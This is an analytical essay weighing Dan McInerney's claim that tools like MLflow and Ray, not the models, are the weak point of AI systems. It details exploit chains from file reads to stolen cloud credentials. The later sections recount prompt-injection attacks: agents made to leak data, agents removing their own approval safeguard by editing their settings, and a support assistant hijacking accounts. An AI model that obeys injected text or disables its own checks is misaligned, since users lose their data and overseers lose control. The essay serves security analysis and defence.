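# Dan McInerney's argument that machine learning infrastructure, not the model, is the weakest point of AI systems

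## What McInerney claims

Dan McInerney, a security researcher and machine learning engineer, argues that intruders are more likely to breach an organization that uses artificial intelligence through the ordinary software around its models than through the models themselves. This is the software engineers use to prepare data and to train, track and deploy models. Much of the public discussion of AI security instead concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. McInerney does not deny that prompt injection works, but he thinks it gets more attention than its practical consequences deserve, and he made that case repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, with varying force.

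He came to the subject from penetration testing, the trade of breaking into an organization's systems with its permission in order to find the weak points. According to SANS, a training organization for security professionals, he did this for Fortune 500 companies for a decade before he became a machine learning engineer. Protect AI, a Seattle startup that sold security software for machine learning, had hired him as a senior security engineer by March 2023. By the time McInerney (2024), in *Adapting Security to Protect AI/ML Systems*, wrote for the trade publication Dark Reading, he led the company's research on AI threats and had seven CVEs in AI tools to his credit. (A CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability.)

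He also worked on huntr, the platform Protect AI launched in August 2023 to pay outsiders who find flaws in AI software. He and his colleague Marcello Salvati said in *AI Threat Research*, an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast recorded in spring 2024, that they were the first to read and judge each incoming report. According to Unit 42, the research group of the much larger security company Palo Alto Networks, he has been a principal machine learning engineer at Palo Alto Networks since August 2025.

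### Building and serving a model

Suppose a company wants to predict house prices. Its engineers collect records of past sales, clean them, and feed them to a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until its predictions fit the records. Those numbers, together with the rules for using them, are the trained model. The engineers save the model to a file. Another program loads the file and returns a price when someone sends it the details of a new house. Engineers call this step inference, or serving. A chatbot works in roughly the same way, but it uses text instead of sales records.

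Hardly any of the work of building and deploying a model happens inside the model itself. Engineers write the training step with a library such as TensorFlow and surround it with other tools, many of them open source. MLflow, for example, records the settings and results of each training run, stores successive versions of a model and helps engineers deploy the version they choose. Ray divides heavy computation among many machines. Engineers usually run such tools as servers that colleagues and other programs reach over a network. The servers need access to datasets and saved models, and often to the passwords or keys for the company's cloud storage.

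A user's message passes through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, and usually through a web server before it reaches a language model. McInerney's argument concerns all the infrastructure around the model, although most of his examples come from the tools engineers use to build models.

### Flaws in code and weaknesses in learned behaviour

McInerney's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of vulnerability. One is a flaw in code. For example, a programmer who writes a file server may forget to check the paths that users request. An attacker can then request a path outside the permitted folder and obtain the server's private keys. Somebody can find and correct the faulty line, then send the correction to every user.

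A language model that obeys an instruction hidden in an email has no such faulty line of code. It learned from data to follow instructions in text, and it applies what it learned to the wrong text. *Securing AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that vulnerabilities that come from data are often hard to pin down yet easy to exploit. The report adds that patches often close them only in part, and are expensive or significantly reduce performance.

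A saved model file seems at first to be part of both the model and the infrastructure. McInerney explained in January 2024 that some formats for saving a model allow an attacker to insert code into the file. The model still makes the same predictions, but the machine that loads it also runs the attacker's commands. This happens because certain Python formats store an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file carries out those instructions, and anyone who can edit the file can add one.

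GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* includes an example of this. Versions of MLflow before 3.11.0 created temporary folders that other users of the same system could write to. An attacker with an account on that system could replace a saved model, and MLflow would run the attacker's code when it next loaded the file. Similarly, CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in the machine learning library Keras, lets a doctored model file run hidden code when loaded.

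Such an attack does not depend on anything the model has learned. It would also work on a file full of random numbers, and the remedies are conventional, such as stricter folder permissions or a safer file format. These cases can therefore be classed as flaws in code, which supports McInerney's argument. But they also make it misleading to say that the danger lies in the tools and "not the model", since a company can patch every server it owns and still download a hostile model.

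### The claim from 2023 to 2025

In his earliest statements, McInerney treats models mainly as something for attackers to steal. In Protect AI's *Employee Spotlight*, the undated notice of his hiring, he urged penetration testers to look for datasets and trained models just as they already looked for credit card numbers. In March 2023 he discussed a flaw he had found in MLflow with the journalist Lucian Constantin for *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, an article in the trade magazine CSO. He said every organization using the tool risked losing its models, an internal server and its Amazon cloud account. He was warning about one product and did not compare the flaw with attacks on models. Both 2023 entries under *Posts by Dan McInerney* on Protect AI's blog also concern MLflow.

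In a broader article for Dark Reading on 10 January 2024, McInerney named MLflow and Ray as examples of tools with flaws "out-of-the-box". He warned that an attacker who took over such a tool could read confidential data, alter models and plant malware. He also discussed tampering with training data, which can corrupt the model itself, and did not rank these dangers.

The claim that infrastructure is the weakest point appears in a talk called "I Hunt AI Engineers", which two events advertised in 2024. The summary for Treefort Music Fest, where the talk was given in Boise on 22 March, makes the weaker claim that the industry's security problem is "not just jailbreaking ChatGPT", meaning using prompts to get around its restrictions. The NolaCon abstract calls the tools that create models the "largest most practical threat surface" of an organization that uses AI. It describes the speaker as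 a full-time AI security researcher who had found flaws allowing remote takeover of popular AI tools. That description fits McInerney well, but neither event's page names the speaker, so the exact wording is only probably his.

He made the claim most strongly in the spring 2024 podcast. He said customers usually began by asking what would happen if they introduced a large language model (LLM), and his answer was that "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM". Salvati added an exception for companies that had "really messed up somewhere". McInerney replied that a company would have to put an API in front of the model, and that attackers would target the API. He added that API security was essentially AI security "at this point", a qualification that matters more as time passes. He later said that tests of the model were useful and that companies should probably do them.

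By 17 October 2024, McInerney's tone was milder. In *4 Ways to Address Zero-Days in AI/ML Security* (2024), he called flaws in machine learning tools "surprisingly common", but he also described two attacks on models as separate potential risks and did not rank the flaws above either. In the first, an attacker emails hidden instructions to someone whose AI system summarizes the inbox. In the second, an attacker uses crafted questions to extract private data on which the model was trained.

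McInerney's subject matter widened again in 2025. He hosted The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Vulnerabilities* (2025), a 24 February episode about Ray, untested model files and the risks of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act. That spring he and Salvati interviewed the security consultant Gavin Klondike for the podcast's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which covers misconceptions about prompt injection and poor security practice around machine learning tools, though the diagnosis is Klondike's. The second part of the interview, *Autonomous Agents Beyond the Hype*, deals with attacks on agents and with defences such as APIs that grant an agent only the access it needs. The interview is McInerney's latest known contribution to the subject. No statement of the claim is known from his time at Palo Alto Networks, so he may not put it the same way in late 2026.

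Some of these versions are easier to defend than others. Few security specialists would object to the "not just" wording, which adds a neglected danger to a familiar one. The remark about networks and language models comes close to ruling out the familiar danger. Protect AI's publications vary in the same way. In its November 2023 vulnerability report, the company located the problem "not in the prompts", while in its public collection of exploits it located the problem "not just" in the inputs. The ranking in the NolaCon abstract is the version most worth testing, because it is specific enough to be wrong but not easy to refute with one counterexample.

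Protect AI also had a commercial reason to emphasize flaws in tools. One of its founders wrote that the company's early research had found considerable opportunities for attackers in the machine learning supply chain, the outside software and files that developers rely on, and gave such flaws the marketable name "AI Zero Days". Salesforce Ventures' *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023), an investor's announcement, likewise presents the distinctive features of machine learning development as a reason to build new security products. But by February 2025 the notes to The MLSecOps Podcast promoted both a product for vetting model files and another for automated attacks on generative AI systems, so the company stood to gain from fear of either danger. Its commercial interest is a reason to look for outside evidence, though hardly grounds for dismissing what its researchers found.

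### The argument in four premises

Put in order, McInerney's reasons come to this:

1. Severe conventional flaws are common in machine learning tools.
2. Exploiting them takes ordinary web-hacking skill and often no password.
3. Success gives an attacker servers, credentials and models.
4. Attacks on a model's learned behaviour seldom yield as much.

Therefore organizations should secure the tools first.

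McInerney supports his first premise with an explanation as well as examples. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, executives wanted AI everywhere, and engineers published small projects that had made their own work easier. Some became popular before any professional had tested them. McInerney did not call the developers foolish, because a company that stops to add security may lose its market to a faster rival. He also observed that machine learning engineers tend to go into the field straight from university, with less experience of system administration or security than other programmers. The tools also handle files constantly. An ordinary web application might just store an uploaded photograph, but a machine learning server accepts large datasets remotely and processes them, which gives an attacker more opportunities.

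This account fits young projects best, but the flaws have not disappeared as the projects have matured. SecurityWeek reported that in August 2026 attackers began exploiting a new flaw in MLflow within hours of its receiving a CVE.

The experience behind the premise is biased towards flaws in software. Salvati estimated on the podcast that 99% of what was on huntr concerned traditional network services and web applications, but McInerney said in the same conversation that huntr offered no bounties for flaws in models at that time. Its reports can therefore show that the tools are weak, but not that they are weaker than the models.

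The second premise also comes partly from Salvati, who said that a tester needs only "basic web hacking skills" to examine these systems. In early 2023, MLflow did not require a password by default. A missing password helps only an attacker who can reach the server, and McInerney's examples describe two different situations. In March 2023, more than 800 MLflow servers were open to the whole internet, according to a count Constantin reported. In the podcast, McInerney imagined a penetration tester who starts with a machine learning engineer's laptop, finds an untested web server nearby and ends up in the accounting department. That attacker is already inside, so the tool did not start the breach, although it did turn a small breach into a large and serious one.

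The third premise follows from the privileges the tools hold, and its strength varies by company. A stolen cloud key may give access to everything or to a single storage folder, depending on its permissions.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth claim. On the podcast, McInerney supported it by noting that OpenAI's bounty programme for ChatGPT excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks. That is weak evidence, because a company may exclude a problem it cannot fix as readily as one it considers harmless. He also implied that model-level attacks usually just make a model slightly biased. This is roughly fair for the system his customers were asking about, a customer service chatbot that can only write replies.

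McInerney's argument is much less fair when applied to a model that can read private documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft, a prompt injection against the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. The programmer Simon Willison explained that an attacker's instructions could make such a system fetch private data and put it in a web link that sent it to the attacker's server. The attack required no flaw in MLflow or similar software. It was also not a network takeover, so McInerney's 2024 remark still holds if read literally, but a company that has lost confidential documents may not care much about the difference. What an attacker can gain from a model-level attack depends on what the model can access, and companies have been giving models access to more and more.

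Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that the tools should come first unless an hour spent on the tools removes more risk than an hour spent on the model. CSET's contrast supports McInerney here, because a patch for a path traversal flaw closes that flaw on every server that installs it, while a defence against prompt injection may take more work and fix the flaw only partly.

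## How ordinary flaws in machine learning tools give attackers control

### From one readable file to a cloud account

CVE-2023-1177, the MLflow flaw McInerney discussed with CSO in March 2023, was in the feature for registering models. After training a model, an engineer can register it by recording its name, version and file location. MLflow accepted the location in the engineer's request without checking that it was a sensible place for a model.

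In Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), McInerney described how he found the flaw in MLflow. He ran a program between his browser and a test server so that he could read and change each request. When he pressed the button to register a model, he saw a file path in the request that the web page had not shown him. He replaced it with the path to his own private SSH key, a file that lets its owner log in to a machine remotely. This seemed to do nothing useful, but he then noticed in his log that another request, which was not in MLflow's documentation, had failed. That request was meant to fetch a named file from a registered model's folder. It failed because he had given the path to a file where the server expected a folder. Once he gave the folder's path instead, MLflow sent him the key.

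MLflow's main download function blocked path traversal, a more familiar attack in which a file path leads outside the permitted folder. McInerney had tried and failed to get around this protection. The undocumented function lacked it, but an attacker did not need path traversal there because they could choose the permitted folder.

The attack required no prior knowledge of the company's systems and no password, because MLflow had no login of its own at the time. Constantin reported that the vulnerability scored 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. CVSS does not measure how often attackers use a flaw.

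An attacker who could read files still needed to find something in them that gave control of the server. MLflow would return any file that the account running it could read. An attacker could first fetch the system's list of users, which also gives the location of their home folders, and then search those folders for SSH keys. With a working key, the attacker could log in, so a flaw that only revealed files could lead to remote code execution, the ability to run one's own commands on someone else's machine over a network.

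Attackers could also reach the company's cloud account. Protect AI examined the configuration of MLflow servers on the public internet and found that seven in ten kept their models in Amazon's S3 storage service. Engineers commonly leave the credentials for S3 in a file with a predictable name. An attacker who copied that file could use the credentials from another computer, without further access to MLflow.

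Each of these steps could fail. Protect AI (2024) said a later MLflow flaw of the same kind made a takeover possible if the server held SSH or cloud keys that MLflow had permission to read. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-xg73-94fp-g449*, also excluded the managed versions of MLflow from Databricks and Microsoft's Azure, and limited the danger to servers whose owners had not restricted access. McInerney's warning to "every organization" using MLflow was therefore too broad, although it was reasonable for a company that ran its own server with the usual settings.

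### Patches and bypasses

MLflow's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.2.1, but Constantin pointed out that the release notes did not mention a security fix. McInerney added that many automated patching systems did not recognize MLflow. A careful company could easily have stayed vulnerable without knowing it.

The first patch was also incomplete. Protect AI published the flaw on 23 March 2023, and four days later a bug bounty researcher reported a way around the patch. The new check looked for locations that started at the top of the server's file system. An attacker could add a dot to write the same location in a form the check did not recognize. On 20 April another researcher reported a second bypass, which used path traversal against the separate file server where MLflow stored models. Version 2.2.3 fixed both bypasses.

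Protect AI's June 2023 sequel, also titled *Hacking AI*, praised the maintainers for their speed. It also reported that 867 MLflow servers were open to the internet when the first post appeared, and more than 1,000 a few months later. These counts include only servers an outsider could find, so they leave out those inside company networks. They also don't measure how many servers were vulnerable or had been broken into.

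Bypasses are common with this kind of flaw because there are many ways to write the same file path, and a check for dangerous ones tends to miss some. GitLab's list of MLflow advisories for 2024 includes several more bypasses, including one that used a hash sign to hide part of the path from the check and another that used a semicolon.

The original feature failed again in 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier skipped the check on a model's location if the request labelled the entry as a prompt. An outsider could again register a private folder and read its files without logging in. CSET's contrast between code and learned behaviour still holds for each bug, but three years of patches did not eliminate the problem, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appears.

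### Servers that run what they receive

H2O-3 is an open-source platform for building models through a web page. It could import a model saved as Java source code, which it compiled and ran to use the model. An attacker could therefore upload a hostile program in place of a model. Protect AI covered this flaw, CVE-2023-6016, in its November 2023 vulnerability report. H2O-3 did not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server could take it over.

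Running users' code is even more central to Ray. An engineer submits a job, such as a training program or any other command, and Ray runs it on a group of machines called a cluster. In late 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox, the researcher Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone with network access to the dashboard, the web page for managing a cluster, could run commands on the cluster's machines.

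Anyscale denied that this was a vulnerability. Ray is supposed to execute the code it receives, and according to its documentation, "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". A firewall that admits only trusted people and programs would keep strangers out even without a login. Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually have a login but postponed the work because it was complex and might break existing systems. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the vulnerability as disputed in August 2026.

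### The attacks on Ray

Many users did not keep Ray inside a trusted network. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had been exploiting Ray's lack of a login for about seven months. Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. The earliest sign of intrusion dated from 5 September 2023, before the vulnerability became public, so at least some attackers probably did not learn of it from the researchers.

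Most of the clusters Oligo identified contained either software for mining cryptocurrency or a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the machine. Ray clusters attract miners because they often have expensive graphics processors. Oligo also found database passwords, SSH keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some tokens would have let an attacker replace a company's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

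Job histories showed that attackers read files of password hashes, the scrambled forms in which a system stores passwords. Oligo showed that most of the other secrets were exposed, but not that anyone stole them. Its findings support McInerney's premise that these tools give attackers a path to credentials and models, but they also suggest that many intruders stole only computing time.

A second campaign became public in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributed it to different attackers who had possibly been active since September 2024. Once inside a cluster, they used Ray's own scheduler to start malware on every machine. They limited their programs to about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, and they shut down rival miners. The code's structure and leftover comments suggested that a language model had written some of it.

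Oligo's researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The total is a poor estimate of the number of victims, because some servers were honeypots, which security researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Still, publicity and clear instructions had not stopped people from putting Ray on the open internet.

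### A flaw or an unsafe deployment?

Lumelsky and Elbaz conceded much of Anyscale's point when they called the problem a "configuration vulnerability at scale". The attackers used Ray's features as Anyscale had designed them, whereas the flaw in MLflow arose because a programmer forgot a check. A company that followed Ray's documentation was safe from strangers on the internet.

But Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network connection. This removes one barrier to outside access, though a firewall may still block it. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo had not heard of the job submission feature or its CVE. The CVE's "disputed" label also made it easier to miss, because many vulnerability scanners ignore disputed entries.

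Anyscale seems to have understood what Ray was for but misjudged how people would run it. The dispute also complicates McInerney's argument. The attacks fairly count as breaches through infrastructure, and they required less skill than the MLflow exploit, but they didn't rely on a conventional flaw that somebody finds and patches. For two years, users couldn't install a version of Ray with a login, so each had to secure the surrounding network.

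Anyscale changed its approach in November 2025. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described the lack of a login as "a missing layer" in Ray's security. Version 2.52.0 let users require a token, a shared secret that must accompany every request, but left the feature off by default. The security company VulnCheck argued in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* that this default was itself a vulnerability and rated its severity 9.3. The CVE programme later rejected the entry, though this does not settle whether the default was wise. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the programme rejected it because it did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry.

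A trusted network did not protect developers from another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explained that the flaw affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers. Ray tried to reject requests from web pages, but its test was easy to fool in Firefox and Safari. If a developer opened a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, the attacker could run commands on the developer's machine. The attacker did not need to get through the firewall, because the developer's browser was already behind it.

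Version 2.52.0 had fixed that flaw nine months earlier. Saglam now recommended tokens for development machines as well as production servers. According to Ray's documentation as of November 2026, tokens are on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Anyscale has moved most of the way towards its critics' position, but clusters on older versions keep the older defaults.

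### MLflow's logins in 2026

MLflow has gained an optional login since McInerney described it in early 2023, but advisories from 2026 show that turning the login on did not always keep strangers out. In February, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that the login came with default credentials written into a configuration file, a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Anyone who knew the credentials could log in as administrator if the server's owner had not changed them.

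Other requests bypassed the login entirely. MLflow's server used two web frameworks, and the login check for the newer one covered only some of its addresses. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), outsiders could submit jobs, read their results and cancel them even when the owner had enabled the login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), which concerns the same job addresses, adds that this could lead to remote code execution, but only if the owner had switched on job execution and allowed jobs that could perform dangerous actions. The two entries overlap, which is one reason not to judge a tool's safety by counting its CVEs.

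The MLflow flaw that attackers began exploiting in August 2026 also involved a missing login. MLflow has a feature called a webhook, which sends a message to a web address the user chooses when something happens to a model. Before version 3.9.0, MLflow did not check whether the address was safe. Later versions did, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* explains that the function for testing a webhook, which required no login, checked only the first address and then followed any redirect from it.

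An attacker could use this to make MLflow contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs running on a cloud machine. Outsiders cannot normally reach this service, but MLflow would return the service's response to the attacker. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers were using the flaw to steal credentials and other secrets.

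The newer attack, like the one McInerney warned about in 2023, starts with a request to MLflow and ends with an intruder holding the company's cloud credentials. Deleting saved keys from the server would have limited the 2023 attack, but it helps less against the newer one because the metadata service issues new keys on request. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

### Why the tools are weak

McInerney blamed heavy file handling, haste and engineers' lack of security experience. File handling explains many of MLflow's flaws. Besides the path traversal flaws, GitLab lists flaws that let archives write files outside their intended folder when MLflow unpacked them, and others that let saved models run an attacker's code. But file handling doesn't explain Ray's missing login or MLflow's unprotected job addresses, which had little to do with files. A somewhat broader explanation, which also covers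 H2O-3, is that many of these tools exist to run code that other people supply, so a missing access check does far more damage than it would in a program that only displays text.

It is harder to establish that haste caused these flaws. Protect AI's June 2023 post said that small numbers of volunteers maintained much of the basic code behind AI, which fits McInerney's account of side projects that became popular too soon. That account fits his main examples less well, because Anyscale maintains Ray and the software company Databricks created MLflow. Anyscale deliberately left a login out of Ray and gave reasons for the delay in adding one. The 2026 MLflow flaws look more like the result of rapid growth, since several were in newer features such as prompts, jobs and an AI assistant, but the advisories do not cover how much time or testing those features received.

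Kyle Gallatin, a machine learning engineer from outside Protect AI, said security was "a little far back" on many practitioners' list of concerns. He had worked at Pfizer and Etsy before joining the careers platform Handshake, and was speaking on the mnemonic security podcast in the episode *ML Engineers these days*, probably recorded in 2024. He guessed that he might try five new software libraries and five new models in a typical week. Engineers often do this in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results, and the code may never reach the shared repositories where companies run automatic security checks. Gallatin admitted that he sometimes downloaded large model files "blindly".

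He also supports McInerney on the importance of conventional security. He said that protecting software and data in the usual ways covered perhaps 95% of what an engineer had to think about in a machine learning application. This was one engineer's offhand estimate, and he expected attacks on models to become more important.

Gallatin blamed ignorance less than McInerney did. He spoke knowledgeably about access controls and private networks, and he said the security staff he had worked with recently understood machine learning better than he expected. He attributed the trouble mostly to the pace of experimentation. He was also describing people who use the tools rather than those who write them, so his account helps explain why Ray ended up on the open internet but not why MLflow's path checks kept failing.

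In one case Gallatin had seen, Google emailed to say that somebody was mining Bitcoin on a notebook server left open to the internet. More training might have prevented that, and so might software that wouldn't start without a login. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, the command that starts a cluster's main machine now fails unless the user has created a token or explicitly turned authentication off.

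## What the evidence shows about tools and models

### What huntr's researchers found

Much of the evidence for McInerney's first premise, that severe flaws are common in machine learning tools, comes from huntr, the bounty programme he worked on. In November 2023, three months after huntr opened, Protect AI (2023) published 15 flaws in tools such as MLflow, Ray and H2O-3. Eight were critical, five were high severity and two were medium. Developers had not fixed six of them, including four critical ones, although Protect AI had reported every flaw at least 45 days earlier. For those six, it could only advise users to restrict access to the software.

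Protect AI published more batches over the following year, including these:

| Report | Flaws | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 15 | 8 |
| January 2024 | 8 | 6 |
| May 2024 | 32 | 7 |
| June 2024 | 31 | about 12 |
| September 2024 | 20 | 3 |
| October 2024 | 34 | 3 |

Sources differ slightly on the number of flaws in two batches. Protect AI counted 31 in June, but SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* gives 32, a dozen of them critical. For October, ChannelE2E's *Open-Source AI, ML Tools Plagued With Vulnerabilities* gives 34, and The Hacker News' *Open-Source AI and ML Models* (2024) gives "a little over three dozen".

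The share of critical flaws was much lower by autumn 2024, but the batches covered different software, so the drop doesn't show that the tools had become safer. The eight flaws Protect AI published in January were mainly in MLflow. Of the 32 published in May, 15 were in LoLLMs and AnythingLLM, two programs for running language models and chatting with them. Several of the 20 published in September were in one tool, Lunary.

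Severity scores are also only a rough guide to harm. In the May batch, Protect AI gave the same score, 7.5 out of 10, to a flaw that let outsiders read files on an MLflow server and to one that let people use a paid feature of Lunary for free.

*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), a study by two researchers at the University of California, Irvine, provides a partial outside check. They collected 6,427 reports from huntr. Some concerned ordinary open-source software, which huntr had covered before Protect AI acquired the platform and turned it towards AI. Among the AI flaws, 48.6% were high severity and 23.6% critical, compared with 24.6% in the two categories combined for all 2022 flaws in the main US vulnerability database. The most common type was path traversal, at 11.3%, followed by faulty access control,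 at 7.6%. This closely matches McInerney's description of the tools.

Ayala and Garcia also found that developers had fixed only 50.5% of the AI flaws, compared with 99.7% of the flaws in ordinary software. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the reports on ordinary software date from 2021 to September 2023, so developers had more time to deal with them. Developers had fixed every flaw in Protect AI's May and September batches, but Protect AI worked with maintainers to get fixes out before it published. The US database was missing 44.4% of the AI flaws with a CVE, so a company that relied on it for warnings would not have heard of them.

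Protect AI's co-founder Daryan Dehghanpisheh told SecurityWeek in early 2024 that submissions to huntr had risen from about three a week at the launch to more than 15 a day. He was counting reports, not confirmed flaws. The Apache Software Foundation later told researchers in a notice, *huntr.com discontinued*, that it would take no more reports from huntr because their volume had "exploded" and their quality had "imploded". It suspected that language models were partly responsible.

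No newer total shows how many of these reports were valid. In November 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025), which had bought huntr that July, advertised a community of more than 19,000 members, but that figure doesn't measure valid reports. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026, partly to spare maintainers the work of sorting through them, and gave no final count of flaws when it announced the change.

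### What the counts can support

These figures are good evidence that severe flaws were common in the tools huntr's members examined, but weaker evidence about machine learning tools in general. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* limited the programme to listed projects that researchers ran on their own machines. On The MLSecOps Podcast, McInerney advised beginners to choose projects with web components, which were easier to attack, to look closely at file uploads and downloads, and to study flaws that others had already found. The advice suited bounty hunters, but it directed them to where he expected flaws, so it may have inflated the share of path traversal flaws.

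The figures can't show whether tools or models are weaker, because huntr paid nothing for attacks on models in 2024. HackerOne, a larger bounty platform with different rules, received a very different mix of reports. According to Help Net Security's *How human ingenuity continues to outpace automated security tools* (2024), 55% of the AI vulnerabilities reported there were "AI safety issues", which HackerOne distinguishes from traditional security flaws. That doesn't show that models are weaker either, because safety issues are often easier to report.

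Huntr has since replaced its bounties for open-source tools with contests against AI agents, though it still pays for flaws in model file formats. One contest, *Inside Job* (2026), offered $15,000 in prizes to people who could talk three AI assistants into revealing secrets or details of their internal tools. A tally of huntr's new findings in 2026 might therefore suggest that models were the main problem, just as earlier tallies suggested that tools were.

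Counts of CVEs have similar limits. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a study by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024 and 4.42% of all CVEs. The researchers used keywords and then a language model to pick out the relevant entries. Of the 6,086 they found from 2018 to 2025, just over half concerned graphics processors and other hardware, including drivers, rather than the software McInerney usually talks about. Nearly half had no severity score.

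The number of CVEs also depends on how hard people look for them. AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attributed to an audit of TensorFlow. Flaws in language-model applications later increased, and they inferred from this that attackers were following AI into production. But a CVE records that someone disclosed a flaw, which attackers may never use. CVE totals also can't show whether software or learned behaviour is the weaker point, because CVEs identify flaws in particular products. Some prompt injection attacks on specific products have CVEs, but a general tendency to obey hostile text doesn't fit that system well.

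### "Hacked through your LLM"

McInerney's case against model-level attacks therefore has to depend on what they let an attacker do. When he said in 2024 that nobody would hack a network through its language model, he assumed that attackers would target the API instead. His example was a flaw that Salvati had found in FastAPI, a popular framework for building APIs. It was a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker knock a service offline. That can be costly, but it doesn't let anyone into the network, so the example shows that APIs have flaws but not that attackers are more likely to get in through them.

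He also cited OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks and prompt injection from its bug bounties. TechTarget reported that OpenAI's 2023 rules excluded model safety issues because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", a reason that had little to do with how much harm they could cause. OpenAI would still pay for problems with prompts and responses if they had a further, verifiable effect on the security of a covered service, according to the rules quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*.

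The scope changed in March 2026, when OpenAI opened a separate programme for safety problems, which covers prompt injection by third parties (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, a researcher must show that an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, and the attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for jailbreaks that involve particular dangers.

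This division makes sense because jailbreaking a chatbot usually produces text that the company didn't want it to write, while someone who injects instructions into another person's agent can use that person's files and accounts. McInerney treated the two attacks as much the same, which mattered less when few companies had agents.

### Attacks on agents

By August 2025, many programmers were using coding agents, which can read web pages and bug reports, edit files and run commands. That month the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report on such products nearly every day. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the first 15, which covered ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Google's Jules, among others.

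In a typical attack, Rehberger hid instructions in something the agent would read. He stole data by having the agent put private information into a request to a server he controlled. Some products allowed requests only to approved sites, but those sites included cloud services on which anyone could set up a server. He could often run code by instructing the agent to run it. Some agents needed the user's approval first, but in at least two cases he could get the agent to remove that safeguard by editing its own settings. A successful attack could let an attacker run commands on a machine and access its secrets, much as the flaws in MLflow and Ray did.

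One of the 15 reports described a flaw similar to those found in MLflow. Anthropic had published a program that gave models access to selected folders, but its check on file paths was too weak to keep them inside those folders. Many of the other problems had no simple fix. Some companies had still not fixed them after 90 or 120 days, and Willison thought this was mostly because doing so would have made the products much less useful.

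Rehberger demonstrated what an attacker could do, but for a long time few cases of real harm were known. In December 2025, Willison wrote in his running collection of notes, *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, that there had still been no headline-grabbing examples. Two incidents in 2026 went beyond demonstration.

The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used Claude Code to sort GitHub bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a carefully worded report title could make Claude run any command. The sorting job had no access to important passwords, but it shared a store of reusable files with the job that released new versions of Cline. An attacker could plant a file there and steal the credentials for publishing software when the release job loaded it. Khan warned Cline, which didn't deal with his report promptly, and someone else used the attack to publish an unauthorized version.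 That version only installed OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, on users' machines, but the attacker could have distributed something much worse.

The other case involved a customer service assistant, the same kind of system McInerney's customers had asked him about. In mid-2026, hackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to link new email addresses to high-profile Instagram accounts, and it did. Willison thought this barely counted as prompt injection, since the attackers had only made a request. Meta had let the assistant complete account recoveries without an adequate check. The attackers took over accounts, a more serious result than the slight bias McInerney had imagined as the usual outcome of an attack on a model.

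### How well defences worked in 2026

Defences have also improved, which helps McInerney's case. In a public challenge that Willison described in June, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 by emailing it, and none succeeded.

Anthropic commissioned a more controlled test of Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and all 720 attempts failed against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In a separate study of 1,053 paid developers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had inserted into a session. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

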